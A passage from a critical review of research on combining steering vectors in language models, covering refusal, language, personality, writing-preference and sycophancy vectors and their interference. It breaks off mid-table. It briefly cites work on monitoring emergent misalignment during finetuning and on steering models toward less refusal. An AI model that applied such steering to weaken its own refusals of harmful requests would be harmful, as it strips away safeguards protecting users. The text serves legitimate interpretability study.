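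Answers can also score well even though their quality has dropped. One German answer to a question about herd immunity and how vaccinations work reads, in translation, "Vaccines protect against infections: – No infection: No illness, no pain." They list it as a success for language and conciseness, but the German has basic grammatical errors and the answer never mentions herd immunity. For language and refusal, they cut answers off at 64 tokens, so that result doesn't cover longer text.

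### The orthogonality conjecture

Kang and colleagues propose that vectors may need to be nearly orthogonal to combine well. They measured the cosines between the three kinds of vector at every depth and found them close to zero, except for a slight positive cosine between language and conciseness at late layers. Since this was also the less successful pair, they suggest that cosine similarity may predict well whether vectors can be combined.

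The evidence for this is correlational and very limited. Kang and colleagues tested only two of the three possible pairs of attributes, and never combined refusal and conciseness without the third attribute. All the cosines are also close to zero, as they would be for almost any unrelated directions, so the study can't show what happens when vectors clearly overlap.

The small overlap between the language and conciseness vectors is also unlikely to have caused the poor results, because it appears at late layers and Kang and colleagues added the vectors at early and middle ones. The cosine between two vectors at the same layer also doesn't show how the earlier vector and the network's response to it have changed the residual stream by the time the later vector is added. The late overlap could still reflect an interaction at those layers, but they didn't measure the steered activations there.

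The sign of the overlap doesn't fit this explanation well either. A positive cosine strengthens both pushes, by 10% if the cosine is 0.1 and the vectors have equal strength at the same layer. It isn't obvious why stronger pushes would make the model fail at either change, unless the vectors were already close to the strength at which text breaks down.

Kang and colleagues also found that the cosine was higher for languages that the tokenizer splits into more tokens. They suggest that the cosine may partly reflect text length rather than a shared behaviour. The conciseness score also depends on length in tokens, so languages that need more tokens for the same content tend to score lower. The cosine and the score could therefore be correlated across languages without one causing the other. This doesn't explain why steering did worse than prompting, since the extra tokens also lower the scores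 of prompted answers in those languages.

An appendix to the paper compares each language's score with its language vector alone to its score after adding one or both of the other vectors. Large drops tended to occur where the cosines between the vectors were further from zero. The clearest example is Qwen 32B, where adding the refusal vector lowered the score only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors have the highest cosine with the refusal vector in late layers.

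Picking two of the nine languages at random would produce this match 1 time in 36. However, the appendix covers 12 combinations of model and attributes and gives no correlation across them, so the match could be a coincidence that stood out. The scores also aren't directly comparable, because a language vector's own score combines language and relevance, while the score for a pair includes a third measure. If language and relevance both stay at 0.9 and the third measure is 0.6, the score falls from 0.90 to 0.77 without any interference. Kang and colleagues call these results preliminary and acknowledge that the relationship is imperfect.

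Other evidence is mixed. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) found that the similarity between concept vectors predicted a model's errors on combinations of concepts in most of its settings. This supports a general link between geometry and composition, but handling concepts combined in an input is a different task from responding to vectors that a developer adds. Raj measured steering directly and found almost no relationship between the size of the cosine and the size of one vector's effect on another behaviour. Even nearly orthogonal vectors can have overlapping effects.

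A better test of the conjecture would use pairs of vectors with a wide range of cosine similarities, such as those for the conversational tones that Ghasemi and colleagues studied. It would measure each vector's effect on both behaviours before combining the vectors, and use the same strengths whether the vectors are summed or applied at separate layers. This would show whether overlap predicts interference and whether using separate layers reduces it.

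## Personality traits: additive scores and correlated directions

Personality is a hard test of adding steering vectors because a trait such as nervousness can affect the answer to almost any prompt. Most of this research uses the Big Five, a standard model in psychology that describes a person by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. One study found that adding two trait vectors together produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Yet several studies, including that one, found large overlaps between trait vectors.

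### Ten vectors for five dimensions

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, made a steering vector for each end of each Big Five dimension. Extraversion, for example, has an Outgoing vector and a separate Solitary one. They used the extraction method from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which needs only a description of the trait:

1. A strong language model writes five pairs of opposing instructions, 40 questions that should bring out the trait, and a scoring guide.
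2. The target model answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. The steering vector is the difference in means between answers that show the trait and answers that suppress it.
4. The steered model answers the other 20 questions, and a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, gives each answer a trait expression score from 0 to 100.

The table gives average scores for single vectors added at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

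| Trait | Unsteered | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Consistent | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Compassionate | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Calm | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

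Dependable and Calm start so close to the maximum that steering can't raise them, and Self-interested hardly responds. A sum that includes one of these vectors is a poor test of additivity for that trait, because the vector has almost no effect on the trait by itself. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of 53 trait vectors in two models, also found no gain from steering one of the models toward Dependable, while Hyperbolic and Impolite rose by about 40 points. The audit reports that the outcome for a pair of traits depends on whether the model already shows them or steering can bring them out.

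The scores don't seem to depend much on the choice of judge. Anthropic and Google models usually gave scores within about three points of GPT-4.1-mini's. On 200 answers from the steered model, GPT-4.1-mini's ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of three human experts.

### The addition test

Feng and colleagues tested a sum by adding the Inventive and Nervous vectors, each with coefficient 1. They also scored Careless, a trait that neither vector targets. The Careless vector has a cosine of 0.60 with the Nervous vector. The additive prediction is the unsteered score plus the change each vector causes alone.

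| Vectors added | Inventive score | Nervous score | Careless score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both, predicted | 88.2 | 45.4 | 11.2 |
| Both, observed | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

For Careless, the prediction is 2.8 + 0.7 + 7.7 = 11.2, exactly the observed score. The other two scores are within a point of their predictions. The table has no error bars, but when Feng and colleagues scored the same ten vectors at the same layer and strength in another experiment, the results differed by up to 1.9 points. The predictions therefore match the scores as closely as the measurement allows, and the exact match for Careless is partly luck.

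This pair is an easy case, however. The Inventive and Nervous vectors each barely change the other's trait score, so the sum only had to preserve two separate effects. Careless is the only trait that both vectors might affect, but the Inventive vector contributes just 0.7 points, which is within the noise. Ignoring that contribution would give a prediction of 10.5, which is nearly as good. The test doesn't show what happens when two vectors both strongly affect the same trait.

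The single-vector scores include an extreme version of that case, because doubling the coefficient is the same as adding a second copy of the vector. The first copy of the Nervous vector adds 32.6 points and the second adds 51.2. For Inventive, the first adds 25.1 and the second adds only 7.7. Both results fit the S-shaped curve that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found.

Feng and colleagues report that questionnaire scores rise linearly with the coefficient, with correlations above 0.9 for most traits. But correlations can be this high even when the curve bends sharply. The judge's Careless scores jump from 2.8 to 83.8 between coefficients 0 and 1, yet their correlation with the coefficient is 0.93 over the four coefficients tested, from −1 to 2.

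### Subtracting a trait

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues kept the Outgoing vector at coefficient 1 and varied the Compassionate vector's coefficient from −1 to 2. The extraversion score stayed within about a point of 85, which they take as evidence that the two vectors act independently. They don't compare the agreeableness scores with those for the Compassionate vector alone, but their other results allow that comparison. The table gives the scores at layer 20.

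| Coefficient of Compassionate | Compassionate alone | With Outgoing, predicted | With Outgoing, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 85.3 |
| 0 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| 1 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 97.3 | 98.4 |

The prediction holds for positive coefficients, where the scores are near the maximum and have little room to differ. At a coefficient of −1, it is off by 13 points, about ten times the margin of error reported for the observed score. Subtracting the Compassionate vector alone lowers the score by 19 points, but subtracting it with the Outgoing vector present lowers the score by less than 6. Feng and colleagues say that they used the same scoring procedure in both experiments, and the scores agree closely at 0 and 1, so a difference in scoring is unlikely to explain the gap. If the result is right, the Outgoing vector prevents most of this drop, so the two vectors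 interfere substantially even though Feng and colleagues present them as independent.

The ten vectors form 40 pairs from different dimensions, and only these two pairs have scores that can be compared with an additive prediction. Feng and colleagues also scored three combinations on a version of the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire. They turned each item into a scenario because a model's description of itself can differ from its behaviour, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5. Adding Outgoing and Compassionate raised both traits. Subtracting Compassionate from Outgoing kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. The traits changed in the expected directions, but Feng and colleagues didn't compare the sizes of these changes with a prediction.

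The full system can add as many as five vectors at once, with coefficients that the model sets for each reply. On 800 role-play scenarios, a judge preferred the steered reply to the unsteered one in 73% to 91% of cases, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the system is useful, but it can't show whether each vector had its expected effect. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most one point, but the system set the coefficients near zero there, so the test hardly measures how much steering reduces accuracy.

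### Overlap between trait directions

Feng and colleagues found cosines of 0.75 between Calm and Dependable, 0.64 between Outgoing and Careless, and −0.71 between Calm and Careless, although they describe their vectors as approximately orthogonal. They argue that these overlaps reflect associations in the training text, such as the stereotype that calm people are reliable, and that the effects still add up predictably. Their evidence for the second claim is the sum of Inventive and Nervous. They chose Inventive because its vector overlaps little with those for Nervous and Careless.

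Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, found a similar amount of overlap between their vectors for the Big Five traits. For each trait, they took the difference in mean activations between 5,000 texts labelled high and 5,000 labelled low, and combined the results from several layers. These are the cosines between their vectors in one unnamed model.

| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
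|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | | | |
| Extraversion | 0.25 | 0.04 | | |
| Neuroticism | −0.55 | −0.41 | −0.46 | |
| Openness | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.68 | −0.48 |

The Neuroticism vector has a negative cosine with every other trait vector, and all the other cosines are positive. Reversing the Neuroticism vector to point toward emotional stability makes all ten cosines positive, with an average of 0.39. The five vectors therefore share a component that points toward the more socially desirable end of every trait.

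When trait vectors are correlated, adding two of them changes how far the model moves along each. If each vector has length 1 and coefficient 1, adding Extraversion and Openness pushes the model 1.68 units along each, instead of the 1 unit each vector gives alone. Adding Agreeableness and Neuroticism to get a kind but anxious character pushes it only 0.45 units along each. Bhandari and colleagues steered one trait at a time, so they didn't test whether behaviour follows this geometry.

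The pattern also appears outside the Big Five. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compared directions for seven traits in four models. The directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and willingness to be corrected had positive cosines with one another on average, and negative ones with those for sycophancy, power seeking and confidence. The average absolute cosine was between 0.24 and 0.42, depending on the model.

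Overlap can come from the texts as well as the model, because a difference in means includes everything that separates the two groups. If the texts labelled high in extraversion also tend to be more curious, the Extraversion vector will include some openness, regardless of how the model represents the two traits.

The extraction method also affects how much the directions overlap. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found nearly orthogonal Big Five directions in Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted each trait's score from the model's activations. Regression can ignore a feature that differs between high and low scorers if it doesn't help predict the score.

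A direction that predicts a trait well isn't necessarily good for steering. Frising and Balcells's directions reliably shifted the model's choices between ready-made statements, such as "I make friends easily", but had limited influence on free writing. This may be because they added the direction only at the last token of the prompt, rather than because they used regression to find it. They also didn't steer the same model with difference-in-means directions to compare the two methods.

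### The cost of strict orthogonality

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues also tried to remove the overlap by making all five directions orthogonal. This reduced the dependence between traits, but they report, without giving figures, that it also substantially weakened the steering effect. They therefore orthogonalized only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5.

Based on the table of cosines, the other four directions together account for 57% of the squared length of the Openness vector. If full orthogonalization removes all of that part from Openness, the remainder has length 0.65. Even when rescaled to length 1, the remainder pushes the model only 0.65 units along the original Openness direction.

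The lost part also carries some of the intended effect. In the paper's examples, the answer steered toward openness expresses excitement about trying new painting styles, and the one steered toward extraversion expresses just as much enthusiasm about meeting friends. Enthusiasm is a plausible part of both traits, so removing it from the Openness vector could lead a judge to rate the answers as less open. Bhandari and colleagues similarly argue that some traits rely on shared meanings that the model needs to write coherently. They add that removing the shared part moves the steering direction outside the model's natural range of activations, so the model responds less meaningfully.

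These explanations predict different results from stronger steering. If the effect weakens only because the push along the original direction is shorter, a coefficient about 1.5 times as large should restore it. If the remaining direction is unnatural for the model, a larger coefficient could mainly damage the text. Bhandari and colleagues don't report a comparison that holds the push along the original direction constant, so their result can't show which explanation is right.

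In a follow-up study, *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) compared unconstrained Big Five vectors with partly and fully orthogonalized ones in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-8B. They found "substantial geometric dependence" between the steering directions and concluded that the traits occupy a "slightly coupled subspace", which limits how independently a developer can control them.

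### Extracting a direction for two traits at once

Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, cite that follow-up study as showing that geometrically independent directions can still have dependent effects on behaviour. They therefore extracted a direction for the combination of traits and measured how much of it a sum of single-trait vectors could reproduce, rather than assuming the two were equal.

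The traits that Zai and colleagues study are the eight "functions" in Carl Jung's theory of personality: thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition, each in an introverted and an extraverted form. Psychologists dispute the theory, and the researchers use the functions only as labels for behaviour. They had three models play more than 2,100 fictional characters and scored each character on all eight functions with a questionnaire.

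The vector for one function is the difference in means between the model's answers to open questions as the ten highest-scoring characters and as the ten lowest. For a joint target, they ranked the characters by the sum of two scores and repeated the procedure. They then looked for the weights w₁ and w₂ that made the weighted sum of the single vectors as close as possible to the joint vector:

u₁₂ ≈ w₁u₁ + w₂u₂.

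The residual is what remains of the joint vector after subtracting the best weighted sum. The joint vector has length 1, so a residual length of 0 means a perfect match and 1 means that the sum reproduces none of the joint vector. The table gives residual lengths, and those in the first two rows are averages over 12 joint targets.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two matching functions | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
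| Sum of two unrelated functions | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Best target (introverted intuition + extraverted thinking) | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Worst target (introverted sensing + extraverted intuition) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Matching functions explain the joint vector much better than unrelated ones do. Zai and colleagues call the remaining residuals in Llama and Qwen substantial, but the fit is better than that word suggests. A residual of 0.38 is 14% of the squared length, which means the cosine between the joint vector and the best sum is about 0.92. For the worst target in Llama, however, the residual is 42% of the squared length.

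The best-fitting weights are often far from equal. In Llama, the fitted weights for combining introverted thinking and extraverted intuition are 0.93 and 0.25. In Gemma, one of the two weights is at most 0.15 for half of the targets, so a single function accounts for most of the joint vector. For Gemma's worst target, the weight of extraverted intuition is −0.69, so the best fit subtracts a function the target is meant to increase.

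The residual is hard to interpret for two reasons. Some characters probably belong to both the single and the joint groups, because a very high score on one function makes a high sum likely. This overlap would make the vectors similar even if the traits didn't combine linearly. But each group has only ten characters, so part of the residual is probably sampling noise. Extracting the same joint vector from a different set of characters would show how large the noise is, but Zai and colleagues don't report doing this.

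They also didn't steer with the fitted sums, so it's unclear whether the missing part affects behaviour. They steered with only one joint vector, for introverted thinking and extraverted intuition in Llama, and it changed both scores. Those scores come from the steered model's answers to a questionnaire, which may not match its behaviour in conversation.

### Which disagreements remain

The studies' geometric results differ less than their descriptions suggest. The largest cosines are around 0.7 in both Feng and colleagues' study, which calls its vectors approximately orthogonal, and Bhandari and colleagues' study, which calls them correlated. Frising and Balcells did find nearly orthogonal directions, but they used a different extraction method, regression, and a much larger model. Their study doesn't show which difference matters more, though there is a clear reason to expect less overlap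 with regression.

How well a single trait responds to steering depends partly on the model. With the same method and scoring, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues raised neuroticism from 1.6 to 4.0 on a five-point scale in Llama-3-8B, but only from 1.0 to 2.0 in Ministral-8B. The evidence for low agreeableness is less clear. Feng and colleagues attribute the weak response of the Self-interested vector in Qwen2.5-7B to safety training, yet steering Llama-3-8B toward low agreeableness scored 4.75 out of 5. The second test also used different questions and a different judge, so we can't tell from these scores whether the models differ.

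The main unresolved question is whether effects still add when trait vectors overlap. The successful sum of Inventive and Nervous is consistent with both the evidence of overlap and the orthogonality conjecture of Kang and colleagues, because those two vectors overlap very little. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) offers indirect evidence of interference, because its method's success rate on several traits at once fell significantly when each vector was trained without the earlier ones applied.

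The vectors in *PERSONA* would allow a more direct test. The Nervous vector has a cosine of 0.60 with Careless but raises the Careless score by only 7.7 points, compared with 81 for the Careless vector itself, perhaps because the score rises steeply only past a threshold that the Nervous vector alone doesn't reach. The Outgoing vector has a cosine of 0.64 with Careless. If all three vectors have the same length, adding Nervous and Outgoing together would push the model 1.24 times as far toward Careless as the Careless vector does. A developer who wanted a sociable but anxious character might then get a careless one, even if each vector alone had only a small effect on carelessness.

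## Writing preferences: combining up to four vectors

A user may have several writing preferences at once, such as wanting an email to be informal, contain a simile and sign off with a funny epithet. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made steering vectors for about three dozen such preferences and added up to four at once. Combining vectors reduced trait expression with every method they tried, and several methods also produced incoherent text. But some methods weaken each vector as more are added, which would lower trait expression even if the vectors didn't interfere with each other.

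### Four ways to combine the vectors

The preferences come from PLUME, which *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) introduced as a benchmark for personalized summaries and emails. Some concern punctuation, such as semicolons or ampersands, and others concern figures of speech, tone or a whole genre, such as a screenplay or a tweet. Subbiah and colleagues extracted a vector for each preference from contrasting examples, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then chose a layer (16 or 20) and a coefficient for each vector by tuning it alone.

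Let v₁ and v₂ be two vectors, α₁ and α₂ their tuned coefficients, and u₁ and u₂ the same vectors scaled to length 1. The four methods are:

- Orthogonalized sum: remove the part of v₂ that lies along v₁, then add both vectors at one layer. The total is α₁v₁ + α₂(v₂ − (v₂ · u₁)u₁).
- Separate layers: add α₁v₁ at the first vector's tuned layer and α₂v₂ at the second's.
- Tuned mean: add (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂)/2 at one layer.
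- Mean of unit vectors: add α(u₁ + … + uₙ)/n at a fixed layer, with one coefficient α for all n vectors.

The orthogonalized sum and the tuned mean require the vectors to share a layer. If two vectors have different tuned layers, both methods become the same as the separate-layers method.

Scaling every vector to length 1 before averaging prevents the longest from dominating the sum, a problem that Ghasemi and colleagues expect to get worse as more vectors are added. It also discards the tuned coefficients, although some traits may need a stronger push than others. Subbiah and colleagues set α to twice the average length of the steering vectors at that layer, which is 58 for Qwen at layer 20 and 8 for Llama.

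### Results for two vectors

Subbiah and colleagues tested pairs with the same prompts and judge they had used when extracting the vectors. The table shows the coherence of the combined text and the change in trait expression from the single-vector score, which averaged about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama.

| Method | Qwen, expression | Qwen, coherence | Llama, expression | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
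| Orthogonalized sum | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit vectors, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit vectors, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Even the smallest loss, 15.7 points, is more than a fifth of the single-vector score. Subbiah and colleagues treat text with a coherence score below 75 as somewhat incoherent, and only the unit vectors averaged above that.

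In Qwen, unit vectors at layer 20 did better than the three tuned methods on both trait expression and coherence. In Llama, the orthogonalized sum kept 7 more points of trait expression than unit vectors at layer 20 but scored 32 points lower on coherence. The coherence difference is far larger than the sampling error, but the expression difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so the ranking by expression in Llama is uncertain.

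Subbiah and colleagues suggest that applying the vectors at separate layers amplifies both traits at once and makes the text incoherent, while using a single layer may let the model balance them. But the orthogonalized sum uses a single layer whenever the tuned layers match, and its text was about as incoherent. Both methods add the vectors at full strength, which is a simpler explanation for the incoherence.

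One trait also tended to dominate the other. With unit vectors at layer 20, the first trait averaged 63.0 and the second 49.7 in Qwen, and the gap was similar in Llama. Subbiah and colleagues report that the imbalance seems worse with unit vectors, which lack separate coefficients to correct it. In Llama, however, the tuned mean had the largest gap, 61.9 to 42.8. These averages probably understate the imbalance within individual pairs, because the first trait may dominate in one pair and the second in another.

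The coherence ratings should be interpreted with care because many of the preferences ask for odd text. A judge may mark down a successful stream of consciousness, or an email full of capitals and ampersands, for being hard to follow. Part of the trade-off between expression and coherence could therefore come from the judge. The judge can't account for all of it, since unit vectors at layer 20 scored higher on both expression and coherence in Qwen.

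### Three and four vectors

Subbiah and colleagues then added up to four vectors on PLUME's own tasks, writing summaries and emails. They measured trait expression with PPCM, the benchmark's score for how well a text matches the requested preferences (the score can be negative). Expression fell with every method as they added traits. With four vectors, most methods scored around zero or below.

*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* reports that access to the user's true preferences raised a model's PPCM by 3.17 points for summaries and 2.91 for emails, compared with a model given no stated preferences. A score near zero is therefore far below the scores possible on this benchmark, though it could still be an improvement if unsteered text scores below zero.

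Output became incoherent with the methods that use tuned coefficients, but with unit vectors it stayed coherent and became more so as the number of vectors grew. Subbiah and colleagues judged that the best balance came from unit vectors at layer 20 in Qwen and from the tuned mean in Llama.

These scores also reflect the change of task. Some single vectors produced their trait much less strongly on PLUME than in the setting used to extract them, and others more strongly. The drop in score from one vector to four on the same tasks is therefore better evidence of how well the vectors combine than the four-vector score alone.

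Some preferences are also hard to satisfy together. A tweet, for example, has little room for several long, flowing sentences, however well the two vectors combine. Prompting the model for both, without the vectors, would show how much of the loss comes from this conflict.

### How much is dilution

Dilution means that each trait gets a weaker push because the method divides by the number of vectors. The mean of n orthogonal unit vectors has a component of 1/n along each of them and a length of 1/√n. The table applies this calculation, which is separate from Subbiah and colleagues' own analysis, to their choice of α. The unit is the average length of a steering vector.

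| Vectors | Push along each | Length of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With four vectors, each trait gets a quarter of the push it would get alone, and the combined vector is half as long. Trait expression should therefore fall and coherence should rise, even without interference. Subbiah and colleagues found this pattern for unit vectors, so this part of their results is weak evidence of interference. Overlap between the vectors would reduce the dilution. With two vectors and a cosine of 0.5, each trait would get a push of 1.5 instead of 1.

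Dilution can't explain the losses at full strength. The separate-layers method keeps every tuned coefficient, yet it lost 26.6 points in Qwen and 18.9 in Llama. The orthogonalized sum keeps all of the first vector and most of the second unless they overlap a lot. If the cosine between them is 0.3, what remains of the second vector pushes 91% as far along its original direction as the full vector would.

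A loss at full strength can come from side effects that add up exactly, as well as from interference. For example, in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) subtracted a sycophancy vector and added a warmth vector to try to make a model warm without being sycophantic. The table compares their scores with the additive prediction.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
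|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Sycophancy subtracted | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Warmth added | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, predicted | 45.5 | 31.0 |
| Both, observed | 51.5 | 30.0 |

The observed warmth score is within a point of the additive prediction, so on this scale there is almost no interference in warmth, although Ogasawara and colleagues attribute the low score to interference. Subtracting the sycophancy vector by itself lowers warmth by 35 points, and the warmth vector adds only 4.5. The sycophancy score is further from its additive prediction, with a difference of 6 points.

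Their remedy steers in a new coordinate system in which each vector has its own axis. It raised warmth to 42 or 43, still well below the unsteered level, and left sycophancy at 51.5. Under their formulas, the total change to the original activations is still a weighted sum of the same two vectors, so the gain must come from different strengths rather than from new directions.

The same ambiguity applies to the writing preferences. Subbiah and colleagues compare each trait's score in a pair with its score when steered alone. This comparison leaves out what the other vector does to that trait alone. If a vector for formal writing reduces slang when used alone, some loss of slang in the pair is an additive side effect. Separating this effect from interference would require scoring each trait under the other trait's vector alone.

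### When a stronger push weakens the trait

Another possible explanation is that the total push was too large, as the low coherence at full strength suggests. If a developer has already tuned each vector close to its best strength, adding a second can take the model past the point where steering helps.

Trait expression can fall beyond that point even when the measurement doesn't include coherence. Ogasawara and colleagues varied the coefficient of a single vector for a trait they call power and compared the logits of two answers to multiple-choice questions. The effect peaked at a coefficient of about 0.5 and then declined. Because they measured logits, the decline can't come from a judge giving low scores to garbled text.

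Results from two of Subbiah and colleagues' methods fit this explanation. For pairs with a shared layer, the tuned mean gives each vector half the strength it has in the orthogonalized sum, apart from the removed overlap. Yet trait expression with the tuned mean was only 1.4 points lower in Qwen and 4.2 lower in Llama, which is within the sampling error, while coherence was 11 and 9 points higher. Such a small drop in expression is expected if full strength was at or beyond the point where expression peaks.

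This comparison is also fairer than most others in Subbiah and colleagues' table. Adding a method's loss to its pair score gives the average score of the single vectors. In Qwen, that average is 75.3 for both the orthogonalized sum and the tuned mean, but about 76.5 for the other methods. Subbiah and colleagues therefore seem to have scored these two methods on a different set of pairs from the rest, probably those that share a layer.

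Adding vectors at separate layers may cause a further problem, because the later vector is applied to activations that the earlier one has already changed. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* attributes both weaker traits and less coherent text to this mismatch. The mismatch could contribute to the losses with separate layers, but it can't explain similar losses when both vectors are added at the same layer.

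### The cost of a single vector

Individual vectors may cause some of the coherence loss before they are combined. The table of results for pairs has no coherence scores for single vectors, so a score of 40.5 doesn't show how much the second vector contributed. When tuning its vectors, *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) chose the layer with the strongest trait expression among those where coherence was at least 50. A vector that barely passes this test leaves little room for further loss when a second is added.

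Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, measured the side effects of single vectors. They steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as the models summarized chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used difference-in-means vectors to steer topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, one at a time. A judge model rated 250 summaries from 0 to 1, and the table shows its ratings for steering toward simpler language.

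| Coefficient | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

A coefficient of 0.5 gave the full gain in simplicity without reducing fluency. Above 1, fluency fell quickly and simplicity did not improve further. The fluency lost with a single vector can therefore be close to zero or very large, depending on the coefficient the developer chooses.

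These ratings suggest what adding more vectors might do. If damage depended only on total length, two orthogonal vectors of the same length, each with a coefficient of 1, would do as much damage as one vector at 1.41, and fluency would be about 0.73. Four such vectors would match a coefficient of 2, where fluency is 0.45. This is only a rough guide, because damage also depends on what is being steered. In Llama 8B, Braun and colleagues found that text quality fell substantially once the toxicity coefficient exceeded 1, while sentiment steering caused milder damage that started later.

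Steering also damaged the text before making it incoherent. Braun and colleagues describe the model first inventing facts that suit the steering direction, then, at higher strengths, repeating words associated with it. In one example, the unsteered Llama-3.2-1B summarized a news article about criticism of the airline Finnair over its flights in Ukrainian airspace. With a positive sentiment vector at a coefficient of 1.5, the summary instead described praise for Finnair's efforts to reassure passengers.

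In a human evaluation of 25 summaries per setting, this model's summaries contradicted the source 4 times without steering and 9 or 10 times with sentiment steering at a coefficient of 1.5 in either direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, the number rose from 1 to 3 or 4. The samples are small, but they show a kind of damage that a coherence score can miss, since a fluent summary can be false. Tests that combine several writing preferences should therefore check accuracy as well as style.

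### Retuning the combination

Subbiah and colleagues conclude that α probably needs to increase with the number of unit vectors. If the vectors are orthogonal, no choice of α keeps both each trait's push and the total length constant. Multiplying α by n restores each trait's original push, but the total becomes √n times as long as one vector. Multiplying α by √n keeps the total length constant, but each trait gets 1/√n of its original push.

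This implies a simple limit. Suppose each trait needs a push of length p and the text stays coherent up to a total length of L. The total for n orthogonal vectors is p√n, so

n ≤ (L/p)².

If the model tolerates twice the push that one trait needs, it can take four vectors. If it tolerates only 1.5 times that push, it can take two. These limits assume that all directions are equally damaging and that the vectors don't interfere, so they are optimistic for orthogonal vectors.

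A developer could also tune all the coefficients together, which Subbiah and colleagues did not do. They note that finding the best four coefficients at once is a complex optimization problem and that they had limited resources for it. Instead, they combined coefficients tuned for single vectors or used one shared value chosen in early experiments. Joint tuning would probably improve the results, perhaps by a lot in the settings where the total push was too large. It would also make adding vectors less convenient, because each new combination would need its own search.

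Larger models may handle combined vectors better. Subbiah and colleagues tested only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Braun and colleagues found that larger models stayed more coherent and faithful at steering strengths that badly damaged smaller ones. No one has yet tested whether this also holds when steering for several writing preferences at once.

Another option is to combine steering with a prompt, which allows smaller coefficients. In Gemma 12B, Braun and colleagues needed a coefficient of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by half a point on a scale from −1 to 1. With a matching instruction in the prompt, 0.5 was enough. Smaller coefficients would leave more room for other vectors, but this experiment combined a prompt with only one vector. Using both at high strengths also damaged the text more than steering alone.

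## Side effects on behaviours that were not targeted

Most tests of combined vectors score only the intended traits and sometimes fluency, so they miss side effects such as increased flattery of users. Three recent studies measured such side effects, but none added two steering vectors together, so they provide only indirect evidence about sums. They show that a single vector can have large side effects and that the angles between vectors predict these effects poorly.

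### A benchmark for side effects

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) expands a benchmark first released in September 2025 as *SteeringControl*. It uses 18 datasets to test refusal of harmful requests, bias, hallucination, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. It also tests four social behaviours: flattery, favouring the developer's own products, posing as a person and trying to befriend the user.

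They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B toward less refusal, less hallucination or less bias, one target at a time, and measured all the other behaviours. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

entanglement = √(mean of (steered score − unsteered score)²),

where the mean covers the datasets that don't belong to the target. If one of four datasets falls by 20 points and the others don't move, entanglement is 10. It is also 10 if all four move by 10 points in any direction. The table gives entanglement in percentage points, averaged over models and methods. It leaves out political views, which have no better or worse direction.

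| Behaviour measured | Less refusal | Less hallucination | Less bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
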